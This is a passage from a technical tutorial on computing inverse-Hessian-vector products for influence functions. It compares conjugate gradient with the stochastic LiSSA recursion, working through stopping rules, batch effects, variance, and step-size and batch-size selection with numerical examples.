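The true error u − s is unknown during a solve, so most stopping rules use the residual, which CG computes anyway. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops when ‖ρ‖² falls below 1% of ‖v‖², or after 20 steps. Because the rule compares squares, the residual can still be a tenth as long as v when it meets this threshold. The paper calculates generalisation bounds for a ResNet-18 image classifier, not influence scores, and its matrix is the identity plus a scaled Hessian, which amounts to a damped Hessian. With enough damping, 20 steps are enough, but for a system with κ = 3,200, the error reduction guaranteed by the convergence bound after 20 steps is less than 2%.

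The error in s can be large even when the residual is small. With the same H = diag(10, 1, 0.1), the query gradient v = (1, 0, 0.09) lies mostly along the steep direction, and the solution is s = (0.1, 0, 0.9). After one step, CG's estimate is u = (0.101, 0, 0.009), and the squared residual is 0.8% of ‖v‖². The 1% rule would stop there, even though the third entry, which accounts for 99% of the squared length of s, is only a hundredth of its correct size. In general, the relative error of u can be up to κ times the relative residual.

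Martens and Sutskever instead stop at step k when the last w steps have contributed less than 0.01% of the total decrease in q since u = 0, where w is the larger of 10 and k/10. Computing q takes no extra Hessian-vector product, since q(u) = −½uᵀ(v + ρ). This rule avoids the erratic behaviour of the residual, but q also gives little weight to flat directions, so slow progress there can look like convergence.

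Extra solver accuracy is also useful only up to a point. For generalised linear models such as logistic regression, Fisher and colleagues bound the difference between a computed influence and the one that unlimited data would give. The bound is the sum of a solver error and a sampling error that shrinks as 1/n. Once the solver error is well below the sampling error, further steps hardly improve the bound. This argument applies when the goal is to learn about the population behind the data, but finding out what a particular training example did to a particular model requires the solution for the actual training set.

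### Why fresh batches break conjugacy

Batch products take much less compute, but CG has to use the same batch at every step. The derivation of β assumes that the matrix in dₖᵀHdₖ₊₁ is the one that step 4 used to update the residual. If the matrix changes between steps, the residuals are no longer perpendicular, the directions are no longer conjugate, and ρ no longer equals v − Hu for any single H.

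Suppose the training data in the running example fall into two batches, with Hessians A = diag(12, 1, 0.1) and B′ = diag(8, 1, 0.1). Their average is H, and each differs from H only in the first entry, by 20%. If CG uses A, B′ and A in its first three steps, it arrives at (−0.15, 1.89, 2.74), far from the solution for H, (0.1, 1, 10). The second direction is conjugate to the first under A but not under B′. The first entry of the residual that CG has recorded is 2.23, while the true value is 2.54, so the stopping rule also uses a wrong value. If CG uses A at every step, it ends after three steps at (0.083, 1, 10). This is the exact solution for A, and it differs from the solution for H only in the smallest entry, by 17%.

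A fourth step, with B′, partly repairs the damage in this small example. It brings the estimate to (−0.07, 0.80, 9.88), although the first entry still has the wrong sign. The damage can be worse in real networks. Martens and Sutskever tried fresh batches and found that they worked poorly and that CG sometimes diverged.

A batch product is an unbiased estimate of Hd, but α divides by dᵀh and β is a ratio of squared residuals. Both operations are nonlinear, so the errors in the products need not average to zero in u, and averaging over more steps doesn't obviously recover the correct answer.

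### One fixed subsample and Hessian-free optimisation

The standard remedy is to draw one subsample and keep it for the whole solve. It comes from Hessian-free optimisation, a training method that Martens applied to deep networks in 2010. At each update, the method approximates the loss by a quadratic, minimises the quadratic with CG, and moves the parameters to the result. CG solves (G + λI)δ = −∇R for the parameter change δ, which is the influence system with −∇R in place of the query gradient. Martens fixed the batch for each CG run, and Byrd and colleagues independently did the same in 2011.

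Hessian-free optimisation showed that CG could handle the curvature of real networks. According to Martens and Sutskever, Hessian-free optimisation needs on the order of a hundred parameter updates where stochastic gradient descent needs 10,000 to 100,000. Each update, however, takes from 10 to more than 300 CG steps. Martens capped CG at 250 steps per update, and on an autoencoder problem the runs consistently reached that cap after the first hundred or so updates.

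With a fixed subsample of B examples, conjugacy and the convergence bound hold again, for the subsample's Hessian H_B. Each step also takes only B/n as much computation as a step on all n examples. For example, using 1,000 of Koh and Liang's 55,000 digit images would reduce the computation per step by a factor of 55.

The drawback is that CG now converges to H_B⁻¹v rather than H⁻¹v, however many steps it runs. The difference is most serious in directions where the subsample has little or no curvature. Suppose a subsample misses the flattest direction of the running example, so that H_B = diag(10, 1, 0). Without damping, the system has no solution. With λ = 0.01, the third entry of the solution is 1/0.01 = 100, compared with 1/0.11 ≈ 9.1 for the damped full-data system. Martens and Sutskever describe this problem for training runs that compute the gradient on more data than the curvature,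 where the gradient favors movement in directions that the curvature matrix does not penalize. Influence calculations are always exposed to this problem because the query gradient usually comes from a test example outside the subsample.

Martens and Sutskever describe a related problem they call mini-batch overfitting, in which CG moves too far along directions that have low curvature on the current batch but high curvature on the rest of the data. They found that this gets worse as training proceeds, which is discouraging for influence functions because people usually compute them at the end of training. In their experience, the best remedies included using larger batches for the gradient and running fewer CG steps.

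Stopping early also helped their training runs because the true loss often stopped improving long before the quadratic did. The later steps moved the parameters beyond the region where the quadratic was accurate, so early stopping acted as a form of damping. The analogy is loose because adding λ shrinks every entry of the solution, whereas CG can overshoot. In the running example, the second entry was 1.87 after two steps, and the correct value is 1. Hessian-free optimisation can also correct a poor solve at the next update, with a new batch, but an influence score normally depends on a single solve.

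### CG in influence calculations

Koh and Liang used CG on two small models. For the digit classifier, they solved the system exactly. An L2 penalty of 0.01 in the training loss keeps the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue away from zero, so CG probably needed far fewer steps than the classifier has parameters (7,840). The other model was a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digit images and kept small because their test required retraining it many times. It had not converged after 500,000 training iterations and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of λ = 0.01 before running CG. They found their stochastic alternative, based on LiSSA, significantly faster on large datasets because each CG step passes through all n examples.

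Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied CG to the language model LLaMA-3.2-1B. They made the problem smaller by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to some of them. The CG solve covered only the thin matrices, which held about 1.2 million parameters, or 0.12% of the model's weights.

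Restricting the computation to the adapter weights omits no weight changes when measuring the influence of fine-tuning data, because deleting a fine-tuning example would leave the frozen weights the same. But the influence of pretraining data can't be measured this way. The restriction also makes the vectors in CG about a thousand times shorter, though each Hessian-vector product still has to differentiate through the full network. The adapters add some flat directions, because doubling one thin matrix and halving the other leaves the model unchanged. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature along these directions is zero, so the system needs damping, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias set λ = 0.01.

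They wanted to clean a dataset of about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, in which people had marked the better summary of each pair. They trained a reward model, which scores summaries, to predict these choices, and used influence scores to find pairs that made the model worse. Their algorithm draws a fresh batch of 20 training pairs at every CG step, a practice that Martens and Sutskever had abandoned. They report neither the step limit nor the final residuals, so it is hard to judge how close their vectors came to the true iHVPs.

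They also ran CG separately for each of 100 validation pairs and then averaged the scores. With a fixed matrix, a single solve on the mean gradient would have given the same averages, because H⁻¹ is linear. With fresh batches, the repeated runs may have averaged out some of the noise.

When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 10% of training pairs with the worst influence scores and retrained, accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Plain dot products between gradients, which need no solver, were better at finding helpful examples. Removing the 30% of pairs ranked most helpful by dot product reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence score left it at roughly 56%. They suggest that curvature matters for detecting harmful examples but less for helpful ones. Inaccurate solves could produce the same pattern,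 and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating it with one larger, fixed batch would test them using little compute.

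## LiSSA, the stochastic Neumann-series estimator

LiSSA comes from a power series for the inverse of a matrix. Each step multiplies a vector by a batch Hessian, subtracts and adds. Unlike CG, LiSSA never divides by a quantity computed from the batch, so the errors in the batch products average out and it can use a fresh random batch at every step.

### From a geometric series to a matrix inverse

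For any number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + ...

With a = 0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. With a = 3, the terms are 1, −2, 4, −8, and the totals swing ever more widely. Convergence is slow when a is close to zero. For a = 0.1, the first ten terms add up to only about 6.5, while the full sum is 10.

The Neumann series has the same form with a matrix A in place of a:

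A⁻¹ = I + (I − A) + (I − A)² + (I − A)³ + ...

Multiplying the sum of the first k terms by A = I − (I − A) leaves I − (I − A)ᵏ, because the other terms cancel. The series therefore converges to A⁻¹ if (I − A)ᵏ shrinks to zero. For a symmetric A, this happens exactly when every eigenvalue lies strictly between 0 and 2.

The largest eigenvalue of a network's Hessian is usually well above 2, so LiSSA applies the series to ηH, where η is a small step size. (As with CG, H can stand for H + λI or G + λI.) The inverse of ηH is H⁻¹/η, so recovering H⁻¹ takes a further factor of η:

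H⁻¹v = η [v + (I − ηH)v + (I − ηH)²v + ...].

A program doesn't have to compute each power separately. Let uₖ be the sum of the first k terms, including the factor η, with u₀ = 0. Multiplying uₖ₋₁ by I − ηH turns each term into the next one, and adding ηv restores the missing first term. Hence

uₖ = ηv + (I − ηH)uₖ₋₁ = uₖ₋₁ − η(Huₖ₋₁ − v).

Each step takes one Hessian-vector product and a few operations on vectors of length p.

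Many papers use a slightly different recursion, which adds v at each step instead of ηv. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that this version converges to H⁻¹v/η, so the user has to multiply the result by η. Forgetting to do so makes every score too large by a factor of 1/η. This doesn't change the ranking of training examples for a query, but with η = 0.001, the predicted changes in loss would be a thousand times too large.

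The starting point varies too. Starting the unscaled recursion from v is equivalent to starting uₖ from ηv, which only skips the first step. Fisher and colleagues start the scaled recursion from v (with the opposite sign, because they solve for −H⁻¹v). This adds (I − ηH)ᵏv to the truncated series, a difference that disappears as k grows.

### The recursion on the running example

In the running example, H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and v = (1, 1, 1), with the solution s = (0.1, 1, 10). The recursion treats each entry separately. For an eigenvalue a, every step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηa, so starting from zero the entry after k steps is

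(1/a)[1 − (1 − ηa)ᵏ].

With η = 0.1, the factor is 0 along the steepest direction, 0.9 along the middle one and 0.99 along the flattest. The first entry is exact after one step, the second is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, and the third is 10(1 − 0.99ᵏ). The last column shows the influence score of the training example with gradient g = (5, 0, −0.1).

| Steps | Estimate u | Score u · g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.49 |
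| 10 | (0.1, 0.65, 0.96) | 0.40 |
| 69 | (0.1, 1.00, 5.00) | 0.00 |
| 100 | (0.1, 1.00, 6.34) | −0.13 |
| 460 | (0.1, 1.00, 9.90) | −0.49 |
| exact | (0.1, 1, 10) | −0.5 |

The score has the wrong sign for the first 68 steps, and the third entry takes about 460 steps to come within 1% of its correct value. CG solved the same system in three steps. CG's advantage is unusually large here because the system has only three eigenvalues, but the recursion is slow in general because it uses the same step size in every direction. An η small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress along the flattest. Stopping early therefore leaves the solution's components along the flat directions too small, much as extra damping would.

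The documentation of curvlinops, a PyTorch library that implements the series for a fixed matrix, describes both problems. The series can converge slowly, or diverge until the program returns invalid numbers, and the documentation recommends CG for better accuracy. The defaults are 100 terms and a scale of 1, which corresponds to η = 1. On the running example, η = 1 would multiply the error in the first entry by −9 at every step.

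### Random batches and the proof of unbiasedness

So far every step has used the full Hessian. LiSSA replaces it with the Hessian Hₜ of a fresh random batch at each step t:

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η(Hₜuₜ₋₁ − v).

The expected value of uₜ is exactly the noiseless estimate after t steps. The proof is by induction. Both recursions start from the same fixed vector, so the claim holds at t = 0. Suppose that it holds at t − 1. The vector uₜ₋₁ depends only on the earlier batches, so it is independent of Hₜ, and

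E[Hₜuₜ₋₁] = E[Hₜ] E[uₜ₋₁] = H E[uₜ₋₁].

Taking the expected value of the whole update gives

E[uₜ] = E[uₜ₋₁] − η(H E[uₜ₋₁] − v),

which is the noiseless recursion. The claim therefore holds at t as well.

This makes uₜ an unbiased estimate of the truncated series. It becomes an unbiased estimate of H⁻¹v only in the limit of many steps. The influence score uₜ · g is linear in uₜ, so the same holds for each score. It doesn't hold for the highest score in a list, because picking the largest values favours examples whose errors happen to be positive.

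The proof works for batches of any size, including a single example. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, justify the sampling by arguing that random samples very likely represent the training set well. The proof doesn't need this assumption, though it is plausible for large batches.

LiSSA must draw the example for each step independently. In the earlier one-parameter model with curvatures 1 and 3, and with v = 1, a run that reuses one example at every step inverts only that example's curvature, so the average over many runs is 0.67. If each step draws its example independently, the average converges to the correct answer, 0.5. A data loader that works through a shuffled dataset also breaks independence slightly, because an example cannot recur until the next pass.

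*Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) introduces p-LiSSA, a variant that replaces H in the recursion with HᵀH, where H contains the second derivatives for a chosen subset of the parameters. Each step draws two independent batches, one for each factor. Using the same batch for both would bias the estimate, because the average of a square differs from the square of an average.

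### Truncation bias and sampling variance

After T steps, the expected squared error of LiSSA splits into two parts:

E‖u_T − s‖² = ‖E[u_T] − s‖² + E‖u_T − E[u_T]‖².

The truncation bias, E[u_T] − s, comes from the missing terms of the series. By the unbiasedness result, it equals the error of the noiseless recursion, so it depends on η, T and the eigenvalues of H but not on the batch size. The remaining term is the sampling variance, which measures how much u_T varies between runs.

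Running the procedure r times with independent batches and averaging the results divides the variance by r but leaves the bias unchanged, since every run omits the same terms. The one-parameter model shows the tradeoff between reducing variance and reducing bias when the number of Hessian-vector products is fixed. The correct answer is 0.5, and 200 products with η = 0.1 and one example per step give the following results.

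| Repeats r | Steps T | Expected estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.494 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.500 | 0.085 |

Two hundred runs of one step all return 0.1, because the first step from zero involves no sampling. One run of 200 steps has almost no bias, but its standard deviation is 17% of the correct answer and further steps would not reduce it. Ten runs of 20 steps are the most accurate of the three. Repeats are a good use of the budget in this model because the bias disappears quickly. In an ill-conditioned system, most of the budget has to go into T before repeats help much. Repeats can also run in parallel, while the steps within a run must be sequential.

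The variance of the estimate can diverge even when its average is correct. Suppose that one training example in ten has a curvature of 10 and the rest have none, so that the average curvature is 1. With η = 0.5, a step multiplies the current error by 1 with probability 0.9 and by −4 with probability 0.1. The average factor is 0.5, so the expected estimate converges quickly. But the average squared factor is 0.9 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5, so the variance grows without limit. Most runs look stable for a few steps and then jump when they draw the rare example. Averaging repeated runs doesn't fix this, because it only divides the growing variance by a constant.

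Klochkov and Liu prove that, in a binary classification problem with many parameters, the expected squared error can go to infinity when batches are too small, even though the expected estimate converges to the solution. A user who computes one query in one run therefore needs the estimate to have small variance as well as being unbiased.

### The same steps as stochastic gradient descent

The quadratic q(u) that CG minimises has the gradient Hu − v, so a gradient descent step on q with step size η replaces u with u − η(Hu − v). This is the noiseless Neumann recursion. Replacing H with a random batch's Hessian gives stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on q, which updates u while the network's parameters θ stay fixed. Fisher and colleagues prove by induction that a single LiSSA run and SGD produce identical sequences if they start from the same vector and draw the same examples.

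The equivalence explains why a run with a fixed step size never converges exactly. At the solution s, the full gradient Hs − v is zero, but the batch gradient Hₜs − v = (Hₜ − H)s usually isn't, so the next step moves the estimate away from s. A smaller η reduces this movement but slows convergence.

In the earlier test, CG alternated between two batches whose Hessians differ only in the first entry (12 and 8), and after three steps it had errors in every entry. If LiSSA instead draws one of these batches at random at each step, with η = 0.1, only its first entry is noisy, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The second and third entries exactly match those in the table of the noiseless recursion. Because g has a large first entry, the score of −0.5 still has a standard deviation of 0.1, which averaging ten repeats would reduce to 0.03.

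The count of n√κ log(1/ε) single-example products that Fisher and colleagues give for CG has a counterpart for SGD, which is roughly

σ²/ε + κ log(κ/ε).

Here σ² measures the sampling noise, and κ uses a bound on the curvature of any single example in place of H's largest eigenvalue. The number of training examples, n, appears only in the count for CG. SGD's count depends more heavily on κ and grows in proportion to 1/ε, so SGD suits rough answers on large datasets better than precise answers on small ones. The bounds are for convex models, but the pattern also appeared in experiments with the fine-tuned language models BART-base and DistilGPT-2. On large datasets, SGD gave a reasonable estimate before completing one pass through the data, while CG reached a comparable error when it had a large computing budget.

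### The original LiSSA optimiser

LiSSA stands for "linear (time) stochastic second-order algorithm". *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2017) introduced it as a version of Newton's method for training models on large datasets, with no connection to influence functions. Each update in Newton's method moves the parameters by −H⁻¹∇R, to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation of the loss. The method needs few updates, but each one requires forming and inverting H.

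Their optimiser first runs an ordinary gradient-based method to get close to the minimum, and then takes approximate Newton steps. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the exact gradient ∇R over all n training examples.
2. Run the recursion S₁ times with ∇R in place of v, each time for S₂ steps, using the Hessian of one random training example per step.
3. Average the S₁ results and subtract the average from the parameters.

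S₁ and S₂ correspond to r and T in the notation for influence functions. Agarwal and colleagues describe the recursion as a "partial" stochastic gradient descent, because only the Hessian is random and the gradient is exact. They consider this essential to their convergence guarantee.

The linear running time comes from restricting the method to generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. For these models, the Hessian of one example's loss is a scalar times xxᵀ, where x is the example's input vector. Multiplying this Hessian by u takes one dot product, x · u, and one rescaling of x, so the time is proportional to p. If x is sparse, as in text data with one entry per vocabulary word, the time is proportional to the number of nonzero entries.

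The main theorem states that if S₁ and S₂ are large enough, each Newton step at least halves the distance to the minimum with high probability. The required depth is

S₂ ≥ 2κ ln(4κ).

The required depth S₂ comes from bounding the truncation bias. After rescaling, the eigenvalues of H lie between 1/κ and 1, so the norm of each power of I − H is at most 1 − 1/κ times that of the previous power. The discarded terms add up to at most κ exp(−S₂/κ), which is less than 1/16 at the required depth.

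The number of repeats, S₁, controls the sampling variance. The proof bounds how large the matrix from a single run can be, then applies a concentration inequality for averages of random matrices. The resulting error is of order κ√(ln(p/δ)/S₁), where δ is the permitted probability of failure, so S₁ has to be of order κ². Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue found across all the single-example Hessians, which makes it at least as large as the κ in the formula for S₂. A single example constrains the parameters in only one direction, so its smallest eigenvalue comes entirely from the regularisation penalty, and κ is very large when the penalty is weak.

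For κ = 100 in both formulas, the theorem requires a depth of about 1,200 and on the order of 10,000 repeats before constants and logarithms. In the experiments, one repeat (S₁ = 1) was often enough. Agarwal and colleagues say their bound may be pessimistic and conjecture that a constant number of repeats suffices. The depth seems to be a more serious limitation. When κ was very large, accelerated gradient methods trained the models faster than LiSSA did.

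The success of S₁ = 1 in optimisation is only weak evidence that it is enough for influence scores. The optimiser computes a new exact gradient after every step, so a later step can correct the noise in an earlier one. An influence calculation has no later step, so any noise left in u goes directly into the scores.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered a simpler estimator that samples individual terms of the series instead of running the recursion. It has similar theoretical guarantees, but the recursion performed better in their experiments.

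### Assumptions that neural networks violate

The proof depends on several properties of the loss. The two-weight network from the discussion of Hessian-vector products shows how they fail. For its one training example, the Hessian has rows (1, 3) and (3, 4) and eigenvalues of about 5.85 and −0.85.

| Assumption | Role in the proof | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Each example's Hessian is positive semidefinite | No step can enlarge the error in any direction | False in general; the two-weight network has an eigenvalue of −0.85 |
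| Each example's Hessian is at most I, meaning no eigenvalue above 1 | No step can overshoot | Requires scaling by a bound that is usually unknown |
| The average loss is strongly convex, meaning that H's smallest eigenvalue is above zero | The series converges at a known rate | False; many eigenvalues are near zero and some are negative |
| The model is a generalised linear model | One product takes a dot product and a rescaling | False; each product requires automatic differentiation |

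If every individual example's scaled Hessian has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, then I − ηHₜ never lengthens a vector, so the variance cannot explode. The model with one steep example in ten violates this condition because that example's scaled curvature is 0.5 × 10 = 5, even though the average curvature is well within the limit.

For logistic regression, a suitable scale is easy to find because the curvature of one example's loss is at most a quarter of the squared length of its input. Deep networks have no comparably simple and tight bound.

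Scaling doesn't help with negative eigenvalues. In the two-weight network with η = 0.1, the component along the negative direction would grow by 8.5% per step, or about 3,600-fold in 100 steps. Switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix or adding enough damping removes this problem.

### Koh and Liang's adaptation

Koh and Liang took only the inner recursion from the optimiser. Their version still starts from the right-hand side, samples a random example at each step and averages over repeats. They replaced the training gradient on the right-hand side with the gradient of a test loss, and kept the parameters at their trained values. They take no Newton steps, so the result of the recursion is the final answer. Wang and colleagues note that "LiSSA" in the influence literature refers only to this recursion.

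Koh and Liang also made the recursion usable for models other than generalised linear ones by computing each product with Pearlmutter's algorithm. Where they had no bound on the curvature, they treated the scale as a setting to tune until the series converged. They suggested using small batches instead of single examples to make the recursion more stable, especially for non-convex models, and they added damping if the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. In the notation used here, the procedure is:

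```
inputs: query gradient v, step size η, damping λ,
        batch size B, steps T, repeats r

total = 0
repeat r times:
    w = v
    repeat T times:
        draw a fresh random batch of B training examples
        h = (Hessian of the batch loss) times w
        w = v + w − η(h + λw)
    total = total + ηw
return total / r
```

This form of the recursion is unscaled, so w must be multiplied by η at the end. The procedure stores only a few vectors of length p, besides the memory each Hessian-vector product requires. With B = 1, computing the iHVP takes on the order of rTp operations, and the dot products with all n training gradients take another np.

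For the digit classifier with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang used r = 10 and T = 5,000. This required 50,000 single-example products, fewer than one CG step on the full dataset, and still predicted the effects of deleting examples accurately. A single repeat gave noisier scores but identified the most influential examples.

That classifier is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so its loss is convex, its curvature is easy to bound, and the original analysis applies. Koh and Liang reported results from CG for their convolutional network, where those conditions fail. They therefore showed that LiSSA works well on a convex model with thousands of parameters, but they did not compare it with retraining on a neural network.

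The original theorem doesn't supply settings for such a network either, because its formulas for S₁ and S₂ require a positive smallest eigenvalue and a bound on every example's curvature. Koh and Liang instead chose T large enough for the estimate to stabilise. This check is reasonable but can mislead. In the running example, the third entry changes by only 0.6% between steps 100 and 101, although it is still 37% below its correct value.

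## Choosing LiSSA's step size, batch size and number of steps

CG calculates its own step lengths, but LiSSA users must choose the step size η, batch size B and number of steps T in advance. A poor choice can make the estimate grow without limit, or leave it far from the solution with no obvious sign that anything is wrong. Most users have set these values by trial and error. In 2024, Klochkov and Liu showed how to derive them from λ and two properties of the Gauss-Newton matrix G: its largest eigenvalue, λmax, and its trace, Tr(G), the sum of its eigenvalues.

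Throughout, the system is (G + λI)s = v with λ > 0. The matrix G + λI is then positive definite, with eigenvalues between λ and λmax + λ, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of G.

### The step-size limit

With exact products, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηa, where a is the eigenvalue. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that η must be below 2/a. The steepest direction has the lowest limit, so the recursion converges if

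0 < η < 2/(λmax + λ).

The largest eigenvalue in the running example is 10, so the limit on η is 0.2. At η = 0.21, each step multiplies the error in the first entry by −1.1, and the error grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. At η = 0.19, the factor is −0.9, so the error alternates in sign but shrinks. With this step size, the third entry comes within 1% of its correct value after about 240 steps, compared with 460 at η = 0.1.

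Many papers, including Wang and colleagues and Klochkov and Liu, use half this limit, 1/(λmax + λ). At this step size no factor is negative, so the error doesn't alternate in sign. The smaller step size at most doubles the number of steps, and it leaves a margin for underestimating λmax.

At η = 1/(λmax + λ), the error along the flattest directions shrinks by a factor of only 1 − ηλ per step, so T has to be several times λmax/λ. *IF-CPS* (2026), an influence method for systems in which software controls physical equipment, uses this step size and bounds the error in a single influence score by

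(‖v‖ ‖gᵢ‖/λ) (1 − ηλ)ᵀ,

where the exponent T is the number of steps. With λmax = 100 and λ = 1, the bound falls to a hundredth of its initial value after 463 steps. It covers only the error from stopping the series early, not the noise from random batches.

### Convergence on average only

With random batches, the expected estimate still follows the noiseless recursion, so the limit above guarantees that the average over many runs converges. A single run can still fail to converge, as the earlier case of one steep training example in ten showed.

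Suppose the model has one parameter, and the curvature h of a random batch has mean a and variance σ². If e is the current error, the error after one more step is

(1 − ηh)e − η(h − a)s.

The second term is fresh noise. The first multiplies the expected squared error by

E[(1 − ηh)²] = (1 − ηa)² + η²σ².

The noiseless recursion has only (1 − ηa)². As *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) points out in an analysis of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), (1 − ηh)² is a convex function of h, so variation in h always raises its average. The variance stays bounded only if the whole expression is below 1, which requires

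η < 2a/(a² + σ²).

For example, suppose one training example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 and the rest have zero curvature. The mean curvature is 1, so the noiseless recursion converges for any η below 2. With a batch size of one, σ² = 99 and the limit on η is 2/100 = 0.02.

Averaging B independent examples divides σ² by B, which raises the limit to 2/(1 + 99/B).

| Batch size B | Largest η with bounded variance |
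|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.005 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 |
| exact products | 2 |

An estimate with bounded variance can still be inaccurate. With single examples and η = 0.01, half the limit, the long-run standard deviation is about as large as the correct answer. At η = 0.001, it is still 23% of the correct answer. A batch of 100 with η = 0.1 gives the same 23% but removes 99% of the initial error in 44 steps instead of about 4,600. Both runs process roughly 4,500 examples, so the larger batch hardly changes the total computation in this model, but a GPU can process the examples in a batch in parallel.

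Koh and Liang use the stricter condition from the original LiSSA analysis, as do Zhu and Cangelosi. It requires that η times any sampled matrix have no eigenvalue above 1. In the example this means η ≤ 0.01, and larger batches don't raise the limit, because a batch of 100 could in principle consist of 100 steep examples. The condition on the variance accounts for how unlikely such a batch is.

Since LiSSA is SGD on a quadratic, research on the stability of SGD near a minimum applies to it. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) derives the exact step-size limit for any number of parameters and proves that it never falls as the batch grows. It also finds that the limit for moderate batches is very close to the limit for exact products. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows, on a small quadratic problem, that changing only the spread between batches changes the limit,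 so the full-data Hessian alone doesn't determine it. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, doesn't help when batches are noisy. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), a momentum coefficient β in that case acts like a step size of η/(1 − β), so β = 0.9 lowers the permitted η about tenfold.

*Stochastic learning flow* notes that typical runs can stay bounded even at step sizes η where the variance diverges. In the example with batches of 100, they stay bounded up to an η of about 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, most estimates look reasonable but a few are wildly wrong, so a user who tests η on a handful of queries may miss the problem.

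### Klochkov and Liu's theorem

Klochkov and Liu extend this analysis to any number of parameters. Let Gₜ be the Gauss-Newton matrix of the batch at step t. Their theorem has two parts. If η < 1/(λmax + λ), the average converges:

‖E[uₜ] − s‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ‖u₀ − s‖.

For the squared error of a single run, they also need a number δ between 0 and 1 such that every eigenvalue of

(I − η(G + λI))² + η²(E[Gₜ²] − G²)

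is at most 1 − δ. With one parameter and no damping, this matrix is (1 − ηa)² + η²σ², the factor derived above. Under this condition,

E‖uₜ − s‖² ≤ (1 − δ)ᵗ (2‖u₀ − s‖² + ‖s‖²) + η²Δ/δ,

where Δ = E‖(G − Gₜ)s‖² is the sampling noise at the solution.

Nobody can check that condition directly for a large network, because E[Gₜ²] − G² is another p-by-p matrix. Klochkov and Liu replace it with the assumption that

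E[Gₜ²] − G² ⪯ (C/B) Tr(G) G,

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues, and C is a constant moderately above 1. They use C = 2.

The assumption comes from the structure of G, which for cross-entropy is the average of ggᵀ over gradients g computed with labels drawn from the model's predictions. The average squared length of these gradients is Tr(G). Squaring ggᵀ gives ‖g‖²ggᵀ, whose average is close to Tr(G)G if the gradients have similar lengths and many different directions. If some gradients are much longer than others, C has to be larger.

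The one-parameter example has very uneven curvature and needs C of about 100. With C = 2, the rule would give a batch size of 2 and η = 1, but at that batch size the variance diverges for any η above 0.04. The rule therefore depends on a good choice of C, and it could fail on a dataset with a few very steep examples.

To test the assumption, Klochkov and Liu compared the traces of its two sides for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the language model OPT 1.3B, with four batch sizes for each. The noise fell in inverse proportion to the batch size, as predicted. A trace sums over all directions, though, so this test could miss a violation along one of them.

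### From the theorem to three settings

The corollary turns the theorem into a recipe:

- η = 1/(λmax + λ)
- B ≥ C · Tr(G)/λmax
- T of order 1/(ηλ)

The batch-size rule follows from a short calculation. Write K for C · Tr(G)/B. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue a, the assumption bounds the factor on the squared error by

(1 − η(λ + a))² + Kη²a.

This is a convex function of a, so its largest value between 0 and λmax is at one of the two ends. At a = 0 it equals (1 − ηλ)², which is (ηλmax)² for the chosen η. At a = λmax the squared term is zero, leaving Kη²λmax. The second value is no larger than the first exactly when K ≤ λmax, which is the condition on B. With a batch this large, noise in the steep directions doesn't slow convergence below the rate of the flattest direction.

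Tr(G)/λmax can be read as the number of directions with curvature λmax that would add up to the total curvature, Tr(G). If a few directions account for most of the curvature, a small batch is enough even for a model with billions of parameters.

The classification problem in which Klochkov and Liu prove that small batches can make LiSSA diverge shows that the rule can't be much weaker. It is a logistic regression with random inputs that all have the same length, so the assumption holds exactly with C = 1. At the recommended η, the expected squared error can go to infinity if

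B ≤ [λmax/(λmax + λ)]² Tr(G)/λmax.

When λ is small compared with λmax, this threshold is almost the same as the recommended minimum for C = 1.

With these settings, the corollary bounds the expected squared error after T steps, up to constant factors, by the sum of two terms:

- a convergence error, (1 − ηλ)²ᵀ (‖u₀‖² + ‖s‖²), which more steps reduce
- a sampling error, (η² Tr(G)/B) vᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹v, which larger batches reduce and more steps do not.

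The sampling term in the corollary appears to be too small, because it includes the noise added by a single step but not the noise remaining from earlier steps. The theorem includes both by dividing by δ, which is about 2ηλ here, but the corollary omits this division. With η = 0.0005 and λ = 5, restoring it makes the bound on the squared error 200 times larger. The batch-size rule isn't affected, but accurate scores may require a batch well above the minimum, or several repeats.

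### Estimating the trace and the largest eigenvalue

Both quantities can be estimated from matrix-vector products, without building G.

For the trace, Klochkov and Liu draw a random vector g whose p entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/p. In the expected value of gᵀGg, the off-diagonal entries of G cancel, because different entries of g are uncorrelated, and each diagonal entry has weight 1/p. Hence

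E[gᵀGg] = Tr(G)/p.

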